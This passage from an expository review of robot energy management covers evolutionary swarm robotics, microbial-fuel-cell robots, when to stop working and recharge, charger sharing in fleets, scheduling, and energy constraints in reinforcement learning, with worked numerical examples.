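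Psycholudic (2026), a more recent art installation, puts three small robots in an arena with a single charging station. A robot calls with light and sound when its power runs low, and the others give up their place at the charger so that a weaker one can keep going. In Brussels, a robot had to benefit from giving way, but here the artists decided in advance that the robot with the emptiest battery charges first. This rule protects the robots but doesn't specify how much any of them should do in return.

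### Survival as the measure of success

Birk used the Brussels arena to study learning. According to Wawerla and Vaughan, his robots learned to choose between recharging and fighting the lamps, and their value function, which scored how well they were doing, was "survivability". Dimming a lamp therefore counted only as far as it helped the robot stay alive. Birk subtitled a later paper "What the energy-level can tell us about a robot's performance", and in this arena a designer can learn quite a lot from the energy level, because robots that neglect the lamps end up with less charge.

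Wawerla and Vaughan object that a robot's owner wants the work done and does not care how long the robot survives. This objection is decisive for most jobs, because Birk's measure needs an environment where unfinished work leaves the robot with less energy, and few workplaces are like that. Uncollected soda cans don't drain an office robot's battery, so a can-collecting robot that maximised its survivability would stay on its dock. Even in Brussels, the measure could not reliably distinguish a hard-working robot from one that relied on its partner's work, since both might have full batteries.

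Most jobs need their own term in the reward, separate from energy upkeep. Miro-E, a small companion robot, had to manage its own energy and also engage its users, and Fujii, Holthaus and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to balance the two. Whoever writes the reward for such a robot chooses by hand how much the job counts relative to energy.

### Swarms that nobody scores

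Evolution can also reward work with offspring. The starting point is mEDEA, an algorithm for embodied evolution, the approach that the Cyber Rodent project used. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) describes how each robot passes mutated copies of its controller's genome to any robot that comes close. After a fixed lifetime, the robot replaces its own genome with one picked at random from those it has received.

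This procedure selects among genomes without measuring performance. A genome reaches many more robots if it makes its own robot roam rather than circle in a corner, so mEDEA favours whatever behaviour spreads genomes. Haasdijk and colleagues use "viability" to mean that the robots keep operating in their environment. They distinguish this from usefulness, which plain mEDEA does not select for.

*MONEE*, by Noskov, Haasdijk and colleagues, introduced a method of the same name that adds credit for work. A robot earns a credit each time it does a piece of its task, such as picking up a puck. When its life ends, it stops moving and becomes an "egg", which collects genomes from passing robots, along with the credits each has earned so far. The egg then picks a parent, favouring genomes with more credits. The passing robots keep their credits, so they can use them again at the next egg.

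To leave offspring, a genome must therefore reach eggs and then beat the other genomes in each one. Reaching eggs depends on the robot moving around and staying alive, and beating the other genomes depends on the robot's work.

Haasdijk and colleagues tested MONEE on 100 simulated e-pucks (small two-wheeled research robots) in an arena about 330 robot lengths on each side. The robots collected red and green pucks by driving over them, and each colour counted as a separate task with its own sensors. The swarm learned to collect pucks without losing its ability to spread genomes. This was a fairly easy test, because a robot that roams in search of pucks also meets more eggs.

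With two tasks, the swarm could have specialised in the easier one. To prevent this, each egg calculates an exchange rate that makes scarce credits worth more. If the genomes in an egg carry 90 green credits and 10 red ones, each red credit must count about nine times as much as a green one to give the tasks equal weight. Haasdijk and colleagues found this market essential for keeping the swarm working on both colours. But the exchange rate only covers the two tasks. MONEE sets no rate between work and survival, so its designers had to find out by experiment how much survival the swarm would give up to collect pucks.

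### Work that shortens the robot's life

Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, made the pucks poisonous. Each puck a robot picked up cut the robot's remaining life by a fixed percentage. A robot started with about 2,000 time steps of life and spent 200 more as an egg. Haasdijk ran every poison level 32 times, then repeated the experiments with eggs that chose parents at random, without regard to pucks.

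The middle column below shows a simple calculation for a robot that picks up five pucks at the start of its life. The last column gives Haasdijk's result for swarms that earned credit for pucks.

| Remaining life lost per puck | Steps left after five early pucks | Pucks collected per step of active life |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | Baseline |
| 2% | 1,808 | About the same |
| 5% | 1,548 | About the same |
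| 10% | 1,181 | About the same |
| 20% | 655 | About the same |
| 50% | 63 | Clearly lower |

The robots kept collecting at nearly the full rate even when each puck took a fifth of their remaining life. The total collected still fell as the poison got stronger, at least partly because robots with shorter lives spent more of their time as eggs. Robots in the swarms that earned no credit learned to avoid poisonous pucks. Even with harmless pucks, those swarms collected far fewer than the credited swarms did at 50% poison.

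This surprised Haasdijk, who had expected that a robot with less time to spread its genome would gain little from a high puck count. He measured how strongly each kind of behaviour correlated with the number of offspring and found that selection for the task was stronger than selection by the environment. To see how this can happen, suppose a cautious robot reaches 20 eggs and wins one in 20, which gives it one child. A collector that lives half as long reaches only 10 eggs, but if it wins one in five, it has two children.

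In MONEE, the trade-off between survival and work depends on how often robots meet eggs and how strongly credits affect the choice of parents, so the designer controls it only indirectly. When parents are chosen at random, the robots keep themselves running but neglect the pucks, while strong selection for credits leads them to collect pucks but live shorter lives. An owner with cheap robots might be happy with short lives, but an owner who had to replace the robots would probably want weaker selection for credits.

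These results are weaker evidence about batteries than they might seem, because the robots could not regain lost lifetime, whereas a robot can recharge its battery. Each puck also took only a percentage of a robot's remaining lifetime, so no single puck could kill it, whereas a robot whose battery runs flat far from the charger is stranded. The robots could not sense their age either, so they could not put off collecting until late in life, when each puck would have shortened their lives by fewer steps. Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues remark in *Co-optimizing for task performance and energy efficiency in evolvable robots* that evolutionary robotics hardly ever considers energy, and they added a battery model to their own simulator to study how it affects evolution.

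### Scoring a robot against its neighbours

In his doctoral thesis, *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2017), Andreas Steyven gave simulated mEDEA robots an energy supply to maintain. He placed 100 robots in an arena with 800 energy tokens. Each robot started with 1,200 units of energy and spent one unit per time step. Each token added 100 units and grew back after 500 steps. A full life lasted 1,500 steps, so a robot needed at least three tokens to complete it. A robot that ran out of energy stayed where it was for the rest of that generation.

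Plain mEDEA picks genomes at random, so a robot that is poor at finding energy can still pass on its genome. Steyven added a measure of how well each robot was keeping up its energy compared with the robots around it:

relative fitness = (own energy balance − neighbours' average balance) ÷ standard deviation of the neighbours' balances

The balance starts from zero when a new genome takes over. Suppose a robot is 100 units down, its neighbours are 500 down on average, and the standard deviation is 200. Its relative fitness is (500 − 100) ÷ 200 = 2. Each robot needs data only from the others within range, so the swarm still needs no central computer.

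In some runs, Steyven's robots used this number to choose among the genomes they had received. In others, they still chose at random, but the number controlled how much each robot broadcast. A robot at or below its neighbours' average did not broadcast, and one that was two standard deviations above it broadcast at full strength. A robot one standard deviation above the average either broadcast half the time or reduced its range from 64 pixels to about 45, depending on the version.

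He ran each experiment 30 times, for 500 generations each. Both versions of controlled broadcasting left the swarm with significantly more energy and more active robots than plain mEDEA, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Control runs in which the broadcasts varied at random did worse, so the improvement came from the fitness measure. Choosing the genome with the highest relative fitness also helped, as did a random choice weighted towards fitter genomes. A weaker method, which compared genomes in small tournaments, made no significant difference.

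Controlled broadcasting would have a further advantage on physical robots, because radio messages use energy. In the version that changed how often robots broadcast, the weaker robots sent fewer messages. Choosing among received genomes, by contrast, requires every robot to keep broadcasting at full range.

Steyven's robots had no job in these experiments. He wanted to solve upkeep first, since a swarm that cannot keep itself running cannot do anything for its user. But his fitness measure, like plain mEDEA, gives robots no reason to do a job. It could also fail to promote upkeep. A robot can score 2 while steadily running down, as in the example above, because it only has to do better than its neighbours. It may also raise its score by eating a token it does not need, because this deprives a neighbour of the token for the 500 steps it takes to grow back.

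How much work robots can do beyond sustaining themselves also depends on the energy supply. Steyven later varied the number and value of the tokens and mapped the swarm's final energy. The map has a "dead zone", a "lean valley", a line along which robots finish with as much energy as they started with, and a region of excess. Robots could presumably sustain a job that used a lot of energy only in the region of excess.

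Other designers specify the split between work and charging instead of evolving it. OpenSwarm's *Swarm-Energy-Replenishment* provides controllers for simulated e-pucks that work and return to recharge, with two strategies for organising the swarm's energy supply that the programmer chooses between. Conditions such as the charging rate affect which strategy is better.

### A robot that runs on flies

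A group at the University of the West of England in Bristol built EcoBot-II in the mid-2000s to get its energy from food. *Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, describes the robot, which weighed 780 grams and had two motors and a set of microbial fuel cells. In each cell, bacteria from sewage sludge digested a dead fly and released electrons and protons. The electrons flowed through the robot's circuits to the other side of the cell, and the protons crossed a membrane to get there. Both then combined with oxygen from the air to form water.

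Before each run, the researchers drained the cells through a resistor until each produced only about 35 millionths of an amp, so that leftover nutrients would not power the robot. They then put only one fly in each cell.

This was far too little to drive the motors continuously, so the robot worked in what Ieropoulos and colleagues call pulsed behaviour. It stood idle until the energy in its onboard store reached a preset threshold, used that energy, and then stopped to accumulate more. The energy went to moving towards a light, measuring the temperature, and sending the reading by radio. An earlier model, EcoBot-I, only moved towards a light and was faster because it did not share its energy among tasks.

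On average, EcoBot-II moved two or three centimetres every 14 minutes. Each move took two or three seconds, so the robot was in motion about 0.3% of the time. In three short runs, it took an average of six hours to travel 50 cm to the lamp, and it transmitted the rising temperature by radio as it got closer.

The researchers also let the robot run until it stopped, without feeding it again. It lasted 11 days on average and 12 at most, and travelled about two metres. Its average speed was less than 0.8 cm an hour, under a tenth of its speed in the short runs. Either the pulses became rarer or each one moved the robot a shorter distance. The lamp was six metres away this time, and the robot never got close enough to detect its heat.

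People did much of EcoBot-II's upkeep. They supplied the flies, and in the long runs they moistened the cells' electrodes once a day for the first five days. Ieropoulos and colleagues claim only partial energetic autonomy. A later chapter, *Artificial symbiosis in EcoBots* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2009), sets a stricter standard that requires a robot to collect enough energy for tasks that need more than it had at the start. EcoBot-II did not meet this standard because the flies it received at the start had to last for the whole run.

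EcoBot-II's circuitry fixed the exchange rate between energy and work. Its builders chose the threshold and how to divide each pulse among the tasks, and the robot could not decide to save energy or skip a temperature reading. It could easily neglect its energy supply, because it headed only for a lamp and had no behaviour that led it to food. It could also fail in the opposite way, holding some charge but doing no work, if the cells became too weak to fill the store to the threshold.

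Its builders suggested several ways such a robot could feed itself. A trap baited with pheromones could catch flies without using electricity. A robot in a sewer could clear blockages and digest what it removed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land* describes a similar idea, mowers and weeders that run on the plants they cut. These robots would have the same incentive to work as the Brussels robots, and probably the same weakness. A mower that runs on grass would get the most energy by cutting where the grass is richest, which may not be where the owner wants it cut, and it would gain nothing by cutting more than it can digest.

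Changing the threshold was a simpler possible improvement. Sludge-fed cells build up sulphide while disconnected, so a longer wait produces a larger burst of energy on reconnection. Ieropoulos and colleagues thought that changing the timing of charge and discharge might improve the robot's performance tenfold, but they did not try it in these experiments.

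## When to stop working and refuel

Unlike EcoBot-II, whose circuitry fixed when it worked, a robot with a charger must decide on every trip how far to run its battery down before it leaves work and how much to recharge it before going back.

### The work–refuel cycle

If a robot keeps repeating the same work–refuel cycle of working, travelling and charging, its long-run rate of work is

work done per cycle ÷ (working time + travel time + charging time)

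If it works at a steady pace, the best cycle is simply the one with the largest share of working time.

Suppose a robot uses 1% of its battery per minute while working or driving. The round trip to the charger takes 10 minutes, and the robot aims to arrive there with 10% left. The battery charges at 2% per minute up to 80%, and at 0.5% per minute above that.

| Charge to | Charging | Travel | Work | Working share |
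|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 min | 10 min | 30 min | 50% |
| 80% | 35 min | 10 min | 60 min | 57% |
| 100% | 75 min | 10 min | 80 min | 48% |

The robot should leave the charger at 80%. Below that level, each extra 1% takes half a minute to charge and powers a minute of work, so the robot works for 67% of the added time. Above 80%, each extra 1% takes two minutes to charge, so it works for only 33% of the added time. The robot already averages 57% of its time working, so charging past 80% lowers that average.

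Wawerla discusses the biological form of the same rule, ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem. An animal feeding in a patch where food is getting scarcer should leave when its rate of intake there falls to its average for the whole habitat. The theorem also implies that animals should stay longer when patches are further apart. Similarly, charging the robot above 80% becomes worthwhile once the round trip takes more than 35 minutes. With a 40-minute round trip, the robot works 29% of the time if it leaves at 80% charge and 30% if it charges fully.

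If the battery charged at a constant speed, the robot should always fill it, because it would then do more work per trip to the charger. This argument for partial charging therefore applies only if charging slows as the battery fills.

Battery wear gives another reason to stop early. *Robust Optimal Task Planning to Maximize Battery Life* (2025) points out that batteries lose capacity when they sit idle at a high charge, and that fast charging also wears them out. *Constrained Optimal Planning to Minimize Battery Degradation of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) builds both effects into a planner, which chooses the robot's upper charge limit, charging current and driving speed to minimise

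wear from charging + wear from idling + λ × task delay

The weight λ sets how much delay the owner will accept to spare the battery.

### Multiplying deficit by cue

These calculations assume that the robot knows where the charger is and how long the trip takes. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, used a rule that needs neither. According to Wawerla, their robots computed two products at each moment:

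- energy deficit × strength of the energy cue
- work deficit × strength of the work cue

and pursued whichever was larger. The deficit is how far the robot has fallen short, and the cue is what its sensors pick up at that moment, such as the brightness of the charger's light.

The multiplication comes from earlier work by Sibly and McFarland. They assumed that the cost of a deficit d grows with d², a form that Wawerla notes they chose purely for mathematical reasons. If the robot can reduce the deficit at speed s, the cost falls at a rate of 2 × d × s, so the activity with the largest d × s cuts the cost fastest. A strong cue suggests that the robot could start reducing the deficit soon.

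For example, let the work deficit be 0.5 and the work cue 0.4, so their product is 0.2. Let the energy deficit be 1 − E, where E is the energy level.

| What the robot senses | Energy cue | It refuels when E is below |
|---|---|---|
| Charger close by | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Charger far away | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No charger in view | 0 | never |

A robot passing the charger at E = 0.6 stops to refuel, although it would have kept working if the charger had been far away. Refuelling early because fuel is near is called opportunism. It can be sensible because it saves the robot most of a later trip.

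The last row shows a serious fault, since a robot that cannot see a charger works until its battery is flat. Spier's solution was an "ambient cue", a minimum cue value that represents the assumption that there is energy somewhere. In this example, the ambient cue must be above 0.2 to have any effect, because even an empty battery has a deficit of only 1. An ambient cue of 0.25 would make the robot start searching at E = 0.2, which may be too late if the charger is far away.

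The rule can also make the robot switch back and forth. The robot in the example leaves the charger at E = 0.75. A minute later it has used 1% of its battery. If the charger still looks almost as bright, the energy product is 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.208, which exceeds 0.2, so the robot turns back. It could repeat this indefinitely without reaching its work.

A simple remedy is to add a bonus to the robot's current activity. With a bonus of 0.1, the robot charges until E = 0.875 and, while it is still near the charger, does not turn back until E falls below 0.625. That gives it a quarter of a battery to move away from the charger. Girard et al. found a similar benefit in a robot that had to "survive" in a laboratory. They controlled it with a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that may help animals choose between actions. Compared with a rule that always picked the strongest option,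 the model avoided dithering and saved energy, partly because it tended to persist with an activity.

In simulations with two resources, Spier and McFarland compared the cue–deficit rule with four others. They concluded that only one of the others ever beat it, and only in one type of environment. That rule estimated costs and chose the closest resource if the preferred one was out of view. But Wawerla reads their graphs as showing that it did about as well as the cue–deficit rule overall, and that simply going to the closest resource did remarkably well. Wawerla and Vaughan also object that an agent using the cue–deficit rule cannot look ahead or account for the cost of switching.

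### The rate-maximising forager

Most robots follow an even simpler rule and go to the charger when the battery falls below a fixed threshold, often 20% in the warehouse systems that Bischoff and colleagues review. The threshold stays the same however far away the charger is. If a robot uses 1% of its battery a minute, 20% is four times what it needs to reach a charger five minutes away, but too little to reach one 25 minutes away.

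In 2007, Wawerla and Vaughan proposed that a robot decide when to recharge based on how much energy the detour would bring in per minute, a method Wawerla describes in his thesis. The robot had to survey a list of sites in a given order as quickly as possible, as a robot boat measuring plankton might. It could recharge at one charging station, or stop anywhere and charge more slowly from solar cells.

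For each leg of the route that the robot could reach on its present charge, the method calculates what it would gain by going via the charger:

(energy gained − energy spent on the detour) ÷ (charging time + detour time)

If the current leg offers the highest rate, and that rate is higher than the solar cells' rate, the robot charges now. Otherwise it goes on to the next site and repeats the calculation.

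Suppose a robot has 60% left, uses 1% a minute and charges at a steady 2% a minute. It could charge now or wait until it is down to 30%. Half of the extra driving comes before it reaches the charger.

| Option | Extra driving | Charge gained | Net gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge now, at 60% | 10 min | 45% | 1.08% |
| Wait until 30%, route passes near charger | 2 min | 71% | 1.84% |
| Wait until 30%, route leads away from charger | 24 min | 82% | 0.89% |

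The robot should wait to charge if its route will pass near the charger later, and charge now if it won't. This is opportunism with look-ahead, because the robot compares charging at a nearby charger now with its later chances to charge.

Wawerla and Vaughan tested the method in 83,300 simulated runs with 20 randomly placed sites, few enough to find the best plan by brute force. They compared it with a fixed and an adaptive threshold. With the fixed threshold, the robot kept enough charge to reach the charger from the most distant site. With the adaptive one, it checked before each leg whether it could reach the next site and then the charger.

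| Method | Extra time compared with the best plan | Same, with errors in estimated travel costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-maximising | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Adaptive threshold | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Fixed threshold | 47.5% | 70.6% |

The rate-maximising method was still faster on routes of 1,000 sites, where brute force was impossible. The adaptive threshold took about 15% longer, and the fixed threshold about 56% longer.

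The adaptive threshold is a fairer comparison than the fixed one, which Wawerla and Vaughan set for the worst case and did not tune. As a result, in one example with five sites, the robot using the fixed threshold visited the charger between every pair of sites. The solar cells also made mistakes less serious, because a robot that misjudged a trip could stop and wait for sunlight. A robot with no second source of energy would need a larger margin, and its errors could cause a loss much greater than 1.6%.

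### When early work is worth more

The survey robot always filled its battery at the charger. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) asked whether it should. They modelled a robot with one work site and one charger, and gave it one unit of reward per second of work. They discounted that reward by γ for every second before the robot earned it.

It is easiest to start with a job the robot does only once. An extra second at the charger delays all of the work by a second, which makes it slightly less valuable, but it also adds some work at the end. Let k be the number of seconds of work that one second of charging pays for. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

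γ^(working time) = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

In Wawerla and Vaughan's example, k was 0.5, so the robot should stop charging when the last second of work would be worth two thirds of the first. With γ = 0.9997 per second, that means 1,351 seconds of work, and the robot needs 2,873 seconds of charging to cover both the work and the travel. The best charging time in their simulation was 2,880 seconds.

If the robot keeps returning to work, each cycle is worth γ^T times the one before, where T is the length of a cycle. With R₀ as the reward from the first cycle, the total is

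R₀ + γ^T R₀ + γ^(2T) R₀ + … = R₀ ÷ (1 − γ^T)

No simple formula gives the best charging time here, but a computer can try every possible value. The simulated robot drew 2 amps while driving and 4 while working, charged at 2 amps, and took 85 seconds to travel each way. The model predicted a best charging time of 1,219 seconds, and the best time in simulation was 1,170 seconds, about 4% less.

A full charge would take 5,040 seconds, so the best plan fills only about a quarter of the battery. Their formula gives these values for the two plans:

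| Charging time | Work per cycle | Working share | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,219 s | 525 s | 27% | 751 |
| 5,040 s (full) | 2,435 s | 32% | 413 |

The short charges earn far more discounted reward, but the robot does less work in the long run because it spends more time travelling. Charging is equally fast at every level in this model, so only discounting makes partial charging worthwhile. At γ = 0.9997 per second, work done 39 minutes later is worth half as much. That may suit an emergency, but it is far too steep a discount for a robot that cleans offices. A designer who picks such a γ for convenience will get a robot that leaves the charger too early. The can-collecting robot had the opposite problem at a low γ and did not recharge at all.

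### When running flat pays

Wawerla and Vaughan argue, against Birk, that an owner values a robot's work and not its lifespan. Taken literally, this means that the robot should sometimes let its battery run out.

When reward is discounted, only two stopping points make sense. The robot should work until it has just enough charge to reach the charger, or until it has none. Going back before the first point only postpones work. The robot should run its battery flat if the work it could do with the energy needed for the trip home is worth at least as much as all its future cycles. Toda's Fungus-Eater faced a similar choice between collecting one more piece of ore and staying alive.

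In the simulated office, the energy for the trip home would have powered only 42.5 more seconds of work. Running the battery flat was still the better choice when the discount factor γ was below about 0.9979 per second. At that threshold, work is worth half as much for every five and a half minutes it is delayed. A whole cycle takes about 13 minutes, so work in future cycles counts for very little. Wawerla and Vaughan give rescue missions as a case where such steep discounting might be reasonable.

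A job with a fixed end can justify running flat even without discounting. Suppose the robot from the first example is at work with 5% charge left, just enough for the five-minute drive to the charger. It can work for five more minutes and stop for good, or it can recharge and come back. If the job ends in 20 minutes, both plans yield five minutes of work, because the second takes five minutes to drive there, five to charge and five to drive back. If less time remains, the robot should run flat.

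Wawerla and Vaughan's calculation leaves out the cost of losing the robot. Even an owner who doesn't care how long a robot lasts has to pay for a new one or send somebody to fetch the old one. In their example, the owner would be giving up a robot for at most 42.5 seconds of extra work. That could be worthwhile if the robot is digging out trapped miners, but not if it is delivering post. So running the battery flat does maximise the owner's reward in some cases, but fewer than their model implies, and a designer who omits the replacement cost from the reward will get a robot that runs flat too often.

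Even a robot that plans its return can't rely on having exactly enough charge to get back. Travel times in Wawerla and Vaughan's simulation varied by up to six seconds, so they had to give the robot a little spare energy.

### Sharing a charger

A robot that shares a charger may have to wait for it. The robot in the first example spends 35 of every 105 minutes charging, so three such robots could share one charger if each arrived just as the previous one finished. If one arrives just after another has docked, it waits 35 minutes, and the share of that cycle it spends working falls from 57% to 43%.

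With more than three robots, charger time becomes scarce, and the best plan yields the most work per minute of charging. Each minute yields 1.5 minutes of work when robots charge to 50%, 1.7 when they charge to 80%, and 1.1 when they charge to 100%. Charging fully therefore reduces a crowded fleet's work by 38%, compared with only 15% for a lone robot.

Wawerla describes two early ways of sharing chargers, both from 2002. Michaud and Robichaud's robots decided when to charge by estimating their remaining operating time, taking every robot's energy into account. Sempe and colleagues' robots could not communicate, and they recharged whenever they sensed a free station. This approach succeeded because the robots could work about eight times as long as they charged, so they seldom got in each other's way. Wawerla warns that visiting a charger with a nearly full battery can waste a lot of time.

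Hospital delivery robots may have much less slack. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated fleets of one, two and four robots with two chargers. If a robot's battery was at or below 25% after a mission, it charged until full. By their figures, charging from 25% takes about 100 minutes and powers 120 minutes of missions, so two chargers can support only about four robots in constant use. The model leaves out the drive to the charger and the energy robots use while waiting for lifts, so the real limit would be lower.

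The robots shared lifts, cleaning stations and loading staff as well as chargers. Using two robots increased the share of late or incomplete deliveries by 0.37 percentage points. Siwek and Świetlicka warn that adding robots can move a queue elsewhere without removing its cause.

Charging robots fully can work badly in a busy fleet. Bischoff and colleagues studied a warehouse with far more robots than charging stations. Before training any policies, they tried simple rules that sent robots to charge when their batteries fell to 20%. Charging to between 80% and 100% exceeded the warehouse's limits on waiting orders, while charging to 40% kept robots available. The simulated batteries charged at a constant speed, so a lone robot would have done best to charge fully. Short charges helped the fleet because they freed the stations and the robots sooner.

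Recalling robots from the chargers when orders were waiting had a similar effect. Under the rule that charged robots to 100%, it cut the time per order by 33% and nearly halved the longest queue.

In this warehouse, a rule that charged robots fully whenever a station was free and no work was waiting took 1,223 seconds per order, compared with 702 for the best hand-written rule. Robots probably started long charges when work was quiet and were still docked when the next rush of orders arrived. With recall, the rule's time fell to 710 seconds.

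### Planned and learned schedules

If the operator knows the jobs in advance, a computer can plan the charging stops along with the work. Kumar, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints*, studied this for a single machine, such as a delivery drone that returns to its depot after each trip. The time it needs to finish a batch of jobs is

total job time + total charging time + h × number of charging stops

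where h is the time it takes to land and connect, however much the drone then charges.

This setup time can make one long charge better than several short ones. Suppose a drone with an empty battery has two deliveries to make. Connecting to the charger takes three minutes, and each delivery requires one minute of charging and one minute of flying. If the drone charges before each delivery, it finishes them at minutes 5 and 10. If it charges once for both, it finishes the first a minute later, at minute 6, but the second three minutes earlier, at minute 7.

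The order of the jobs also affects the average wait. Suppose trip A takes one minute and needs ten minutes of charging beforehand, while trip B takes two minutes and needs one minute of charging, with no setup time. Flying A first completes the deliveries at minutes 11 and 14, while flying B first completes them at minutes 3 and 14. The usual advice to do the shortest trip first is therefore wrong here.

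Kumar and colleagues classified 32 versions of the problem by how hard it is to find the best schedule. Without setup time, 14 of the 16 versions that allow partial charging have fast exact methods. If every charge must fill the battery, 12 of the 16 are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly as the number of jobs grows. With setup time, 24 of the 32 are NP-hard, whether or not the drone may charge partially, and the only easy versions left are those in which every job uses the same energy. Kumar and colleagues offer approximate methods for the hard versions. One finishes a batch within 25% of the shortest possible time when every charge is full and setup takes no time.

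Their model covers one machine with its own charger. For teams, *The Autonomous Recharging Problem* frames the task as planning when, where and how each robot should recharge, and proposes a market-based solution. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) prevents queues by spacing out the robots' returns. The robots repeatedly propose new search paths, and the planner checks that each path leaves enough energy in reserve and a minimum gap between any two returns. If a path fails the check, the first robot in the order goes back to charge while the others continue searching.

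Planning ahead is difficult in a warehouse where new orders keep arriving. Bischoff and colleagues cite an exact method that could handle up to 144 tasks, but their own simulation had 400,000 orders, so they used reinforcement learning. Robots following the best learned policy without recall drove about 6% further than those following the best hand-written rule, probably because they charged for shorter periods and so visited the stations more often. The extra visits were worthwhile in the simulation, which did not model battery wear. If each visit wore out the battery or needed several minutes to connect, the same policy might well lose its advantage.

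## Energy set as a limit instead of a reward

In Bischoff and colleagues' warehouse, a fixed rule sent every robot at or below 20% charge to a charging station, whatever the learned policy preferred. A designer can treat the whole problem this way, leaving the task reward alone and forbidding depletion. The robot then has to

maximise the discounted sum of task rewards, subject to E(t) ≥ E_min at every step t

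where E_min is the lowest energy level the designer will accept. The condition on E(t) is an energy constraint.

Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so the designer still needs a way to enforce the energy constraint. One option is to penalise violations and adjust the size of the penalty automatically. Another is to remove the actions that would cause them.

### A penalty whose size is learned

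The self-adjusting penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The robot maximises

task reward − λ × number of depletions

while a second process changes λ. It raises λ when the robot runs flat more often than the designer allows, and lowers it, though never below zero, when the robot runs flat less often.

If λ is the only penalty for a rescue, the best policy for the can-collecting robot at γ = 0.9 is to run flat rather than recharge whenever λ is below about 0.71 cans. It then needs about 13 rescues per 100 periods. If the owner allows only one, λ starts at zero and changes by 0.01 × (rescues − 1) after each round of 100 periods. If the robot relearns its best policy after each change, λ rises by about 0.12 per round and passes 0.71 after six rounds. The robot then recharges and needs no rescues, so λ falls by 0.01 per round until it drops below 0.71 and the robot runs flat for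 another round.

In the long run, the robot runs flat in about one round in 13, which averages one rescue per 100 periods, the limit the owner set. Nobody had to guess the right penalty, but the robot keeps to the limit only on average, and all its rescues come in occasional bad rounds. If the owner allows no rescues, λ rises past 0.71 and stays there, because nothing lowers it. Even then, the robot has to be rescued about 80 times before the penalty is large enough.

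*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) points out that constrained reinforcement learning usually limits an expected total, which is the wrong kind of limit for a battery. Suppose a robot with 100 units of charge uses 60 units on half of its trips and would need 120 on the other half. It satisfies an average limit of 90 units per trip but gets stranded on half of its trips. To prevent depletion, the limit has to keep the charge above zero at every moment.

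### Blocking moves that lead too far from the charger

Action masking removes forbidden actions before the robot chooses. Theile and colleagues used it to stop their simulated drones from running out of charge. For every cell on the map, their program counts the steps to the nearest landing zone, including one step for the landing itself. It allows a move only if the drone would have enough charge left to cover the steps from its new cell.

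Suppose a drone is eight cells from its landing zone with enough charge for ten steps. Flying one cell further away would leave it nine cells out with nine steps of charge, and it would need ten to return and land. The program blocks that move by setting the network's score for it to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The drone can still fly towards the landing zone.

When Theile and colleagues used a weaker mask that blocked only impossible actions, such as taking off in mid-air, the drones still crashed in 10 to 20% of training episodes and never completed a mission. With the full mask they never crashed, even at the start of training, and they learned the task early. Drones trained on a single map completed every test mission there, in 24 to 31% fewer steps on average than drones following a hand-written rule, which flew to the nearest reachable uncovered area and recharged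 when they could reach no more. Both had the same battery limit, so the trained drones saved steps by planning their flights better. The rule-following drones tended to leave small patches that needed another flight.

A masked drone never has to run out of energy, because its designer has already worked out where that would happen. To do this, the designer needs a map and a reliable figure for how much energy each move uses.

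A drone can still waste its charge while staying within the limit, as some did by repeating the same trip. On an unfamiliar map with a long barrier across the middle, drones trained on ten other maps completed only 35% of their missions. The mask still applied there, so in the failed missions the drones presumably ran out of time rather than power.

The mask gives a drone no reason to keep a reserve either. On one mission, a drone trained for that map finished 17 steps sooner than a more general one. Much of the difference came from landing with less charge, which saved it the equivalent of 11 charging steps.

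### Guaranteeing a way back when moves can go wrong

In Theile's simulation, every move used one unit of charge and took the drone exactly to its intended position. An underwater vehicle's moves are less predictable because a current can push it off course. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) handles this uncertainty with a consumption Markov decision process. A Markov decision process lists states, actions and the probability of each outcome. The consumption version adds the amount of energy each action uses, a battery capacity, and a set of reload states where the battery refills instantly. The paper's algorithm looks for a strategy under which the vehicle never runs out of energy and reaches a target with probability 1.

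In one of their examples, the robot has a capacity of 20 units of energy. From its starting point, returning to a reload state uses 2 units and trying to reach the target uses 5. The attempt succeeds half the time. If it fails, the robot needs 3 units to get back to the starting point and 2 more to reach the reload state. It should therefore try only when it has at least 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 units, and otherwise reload.

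After reloading, the robot arrives at the starting point with 19 units. If its first attempt fails, it has 11 left, which is enough for another. If that fails too, it has 3 left and returns to reload. Each full battery gives it two attempts and a 75% chance of success, so the chance that it still hasn't reached the target after five full batteries is less than one in a thousand. A strategy that ignored the battery would have to choose the same action every time, so it would either never try for the target or risk running flat.

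The guarantee covers only whether the robot gets there, and Blahoudek and colleagues show how weak it can be in practice. They simulated an underwater vehicle on a 20 by 20 grid with one reload state and one target. Weak moves used little energy, but the current could push the vehicle off course. Strong moves always took it in the intended direction but used much more energy. The basic algorithm picked the actions that needed the least energy if they turned out well, and broke ties at random. Blahoudek and colleagues then changed it to break ties in favour of the action most likely to turn out as hoped, and finally to ignore unlikely outcomes in its first round of planning.

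| Strategy | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Basic | Over 200 |
| Break ties by likelihood | 51 |
| Also disregard outcomes below 30% | 20 |
| Also disregard outcomes below 50% | 15 |

All four strategies have the same guarantee, but the basic one did not reach the target within 200 steps in any of 10,000 runs. The fastest strategy used strong moves almost exclusively, so the vehicle reached the target sooner but used more energy, which the limit allowed.

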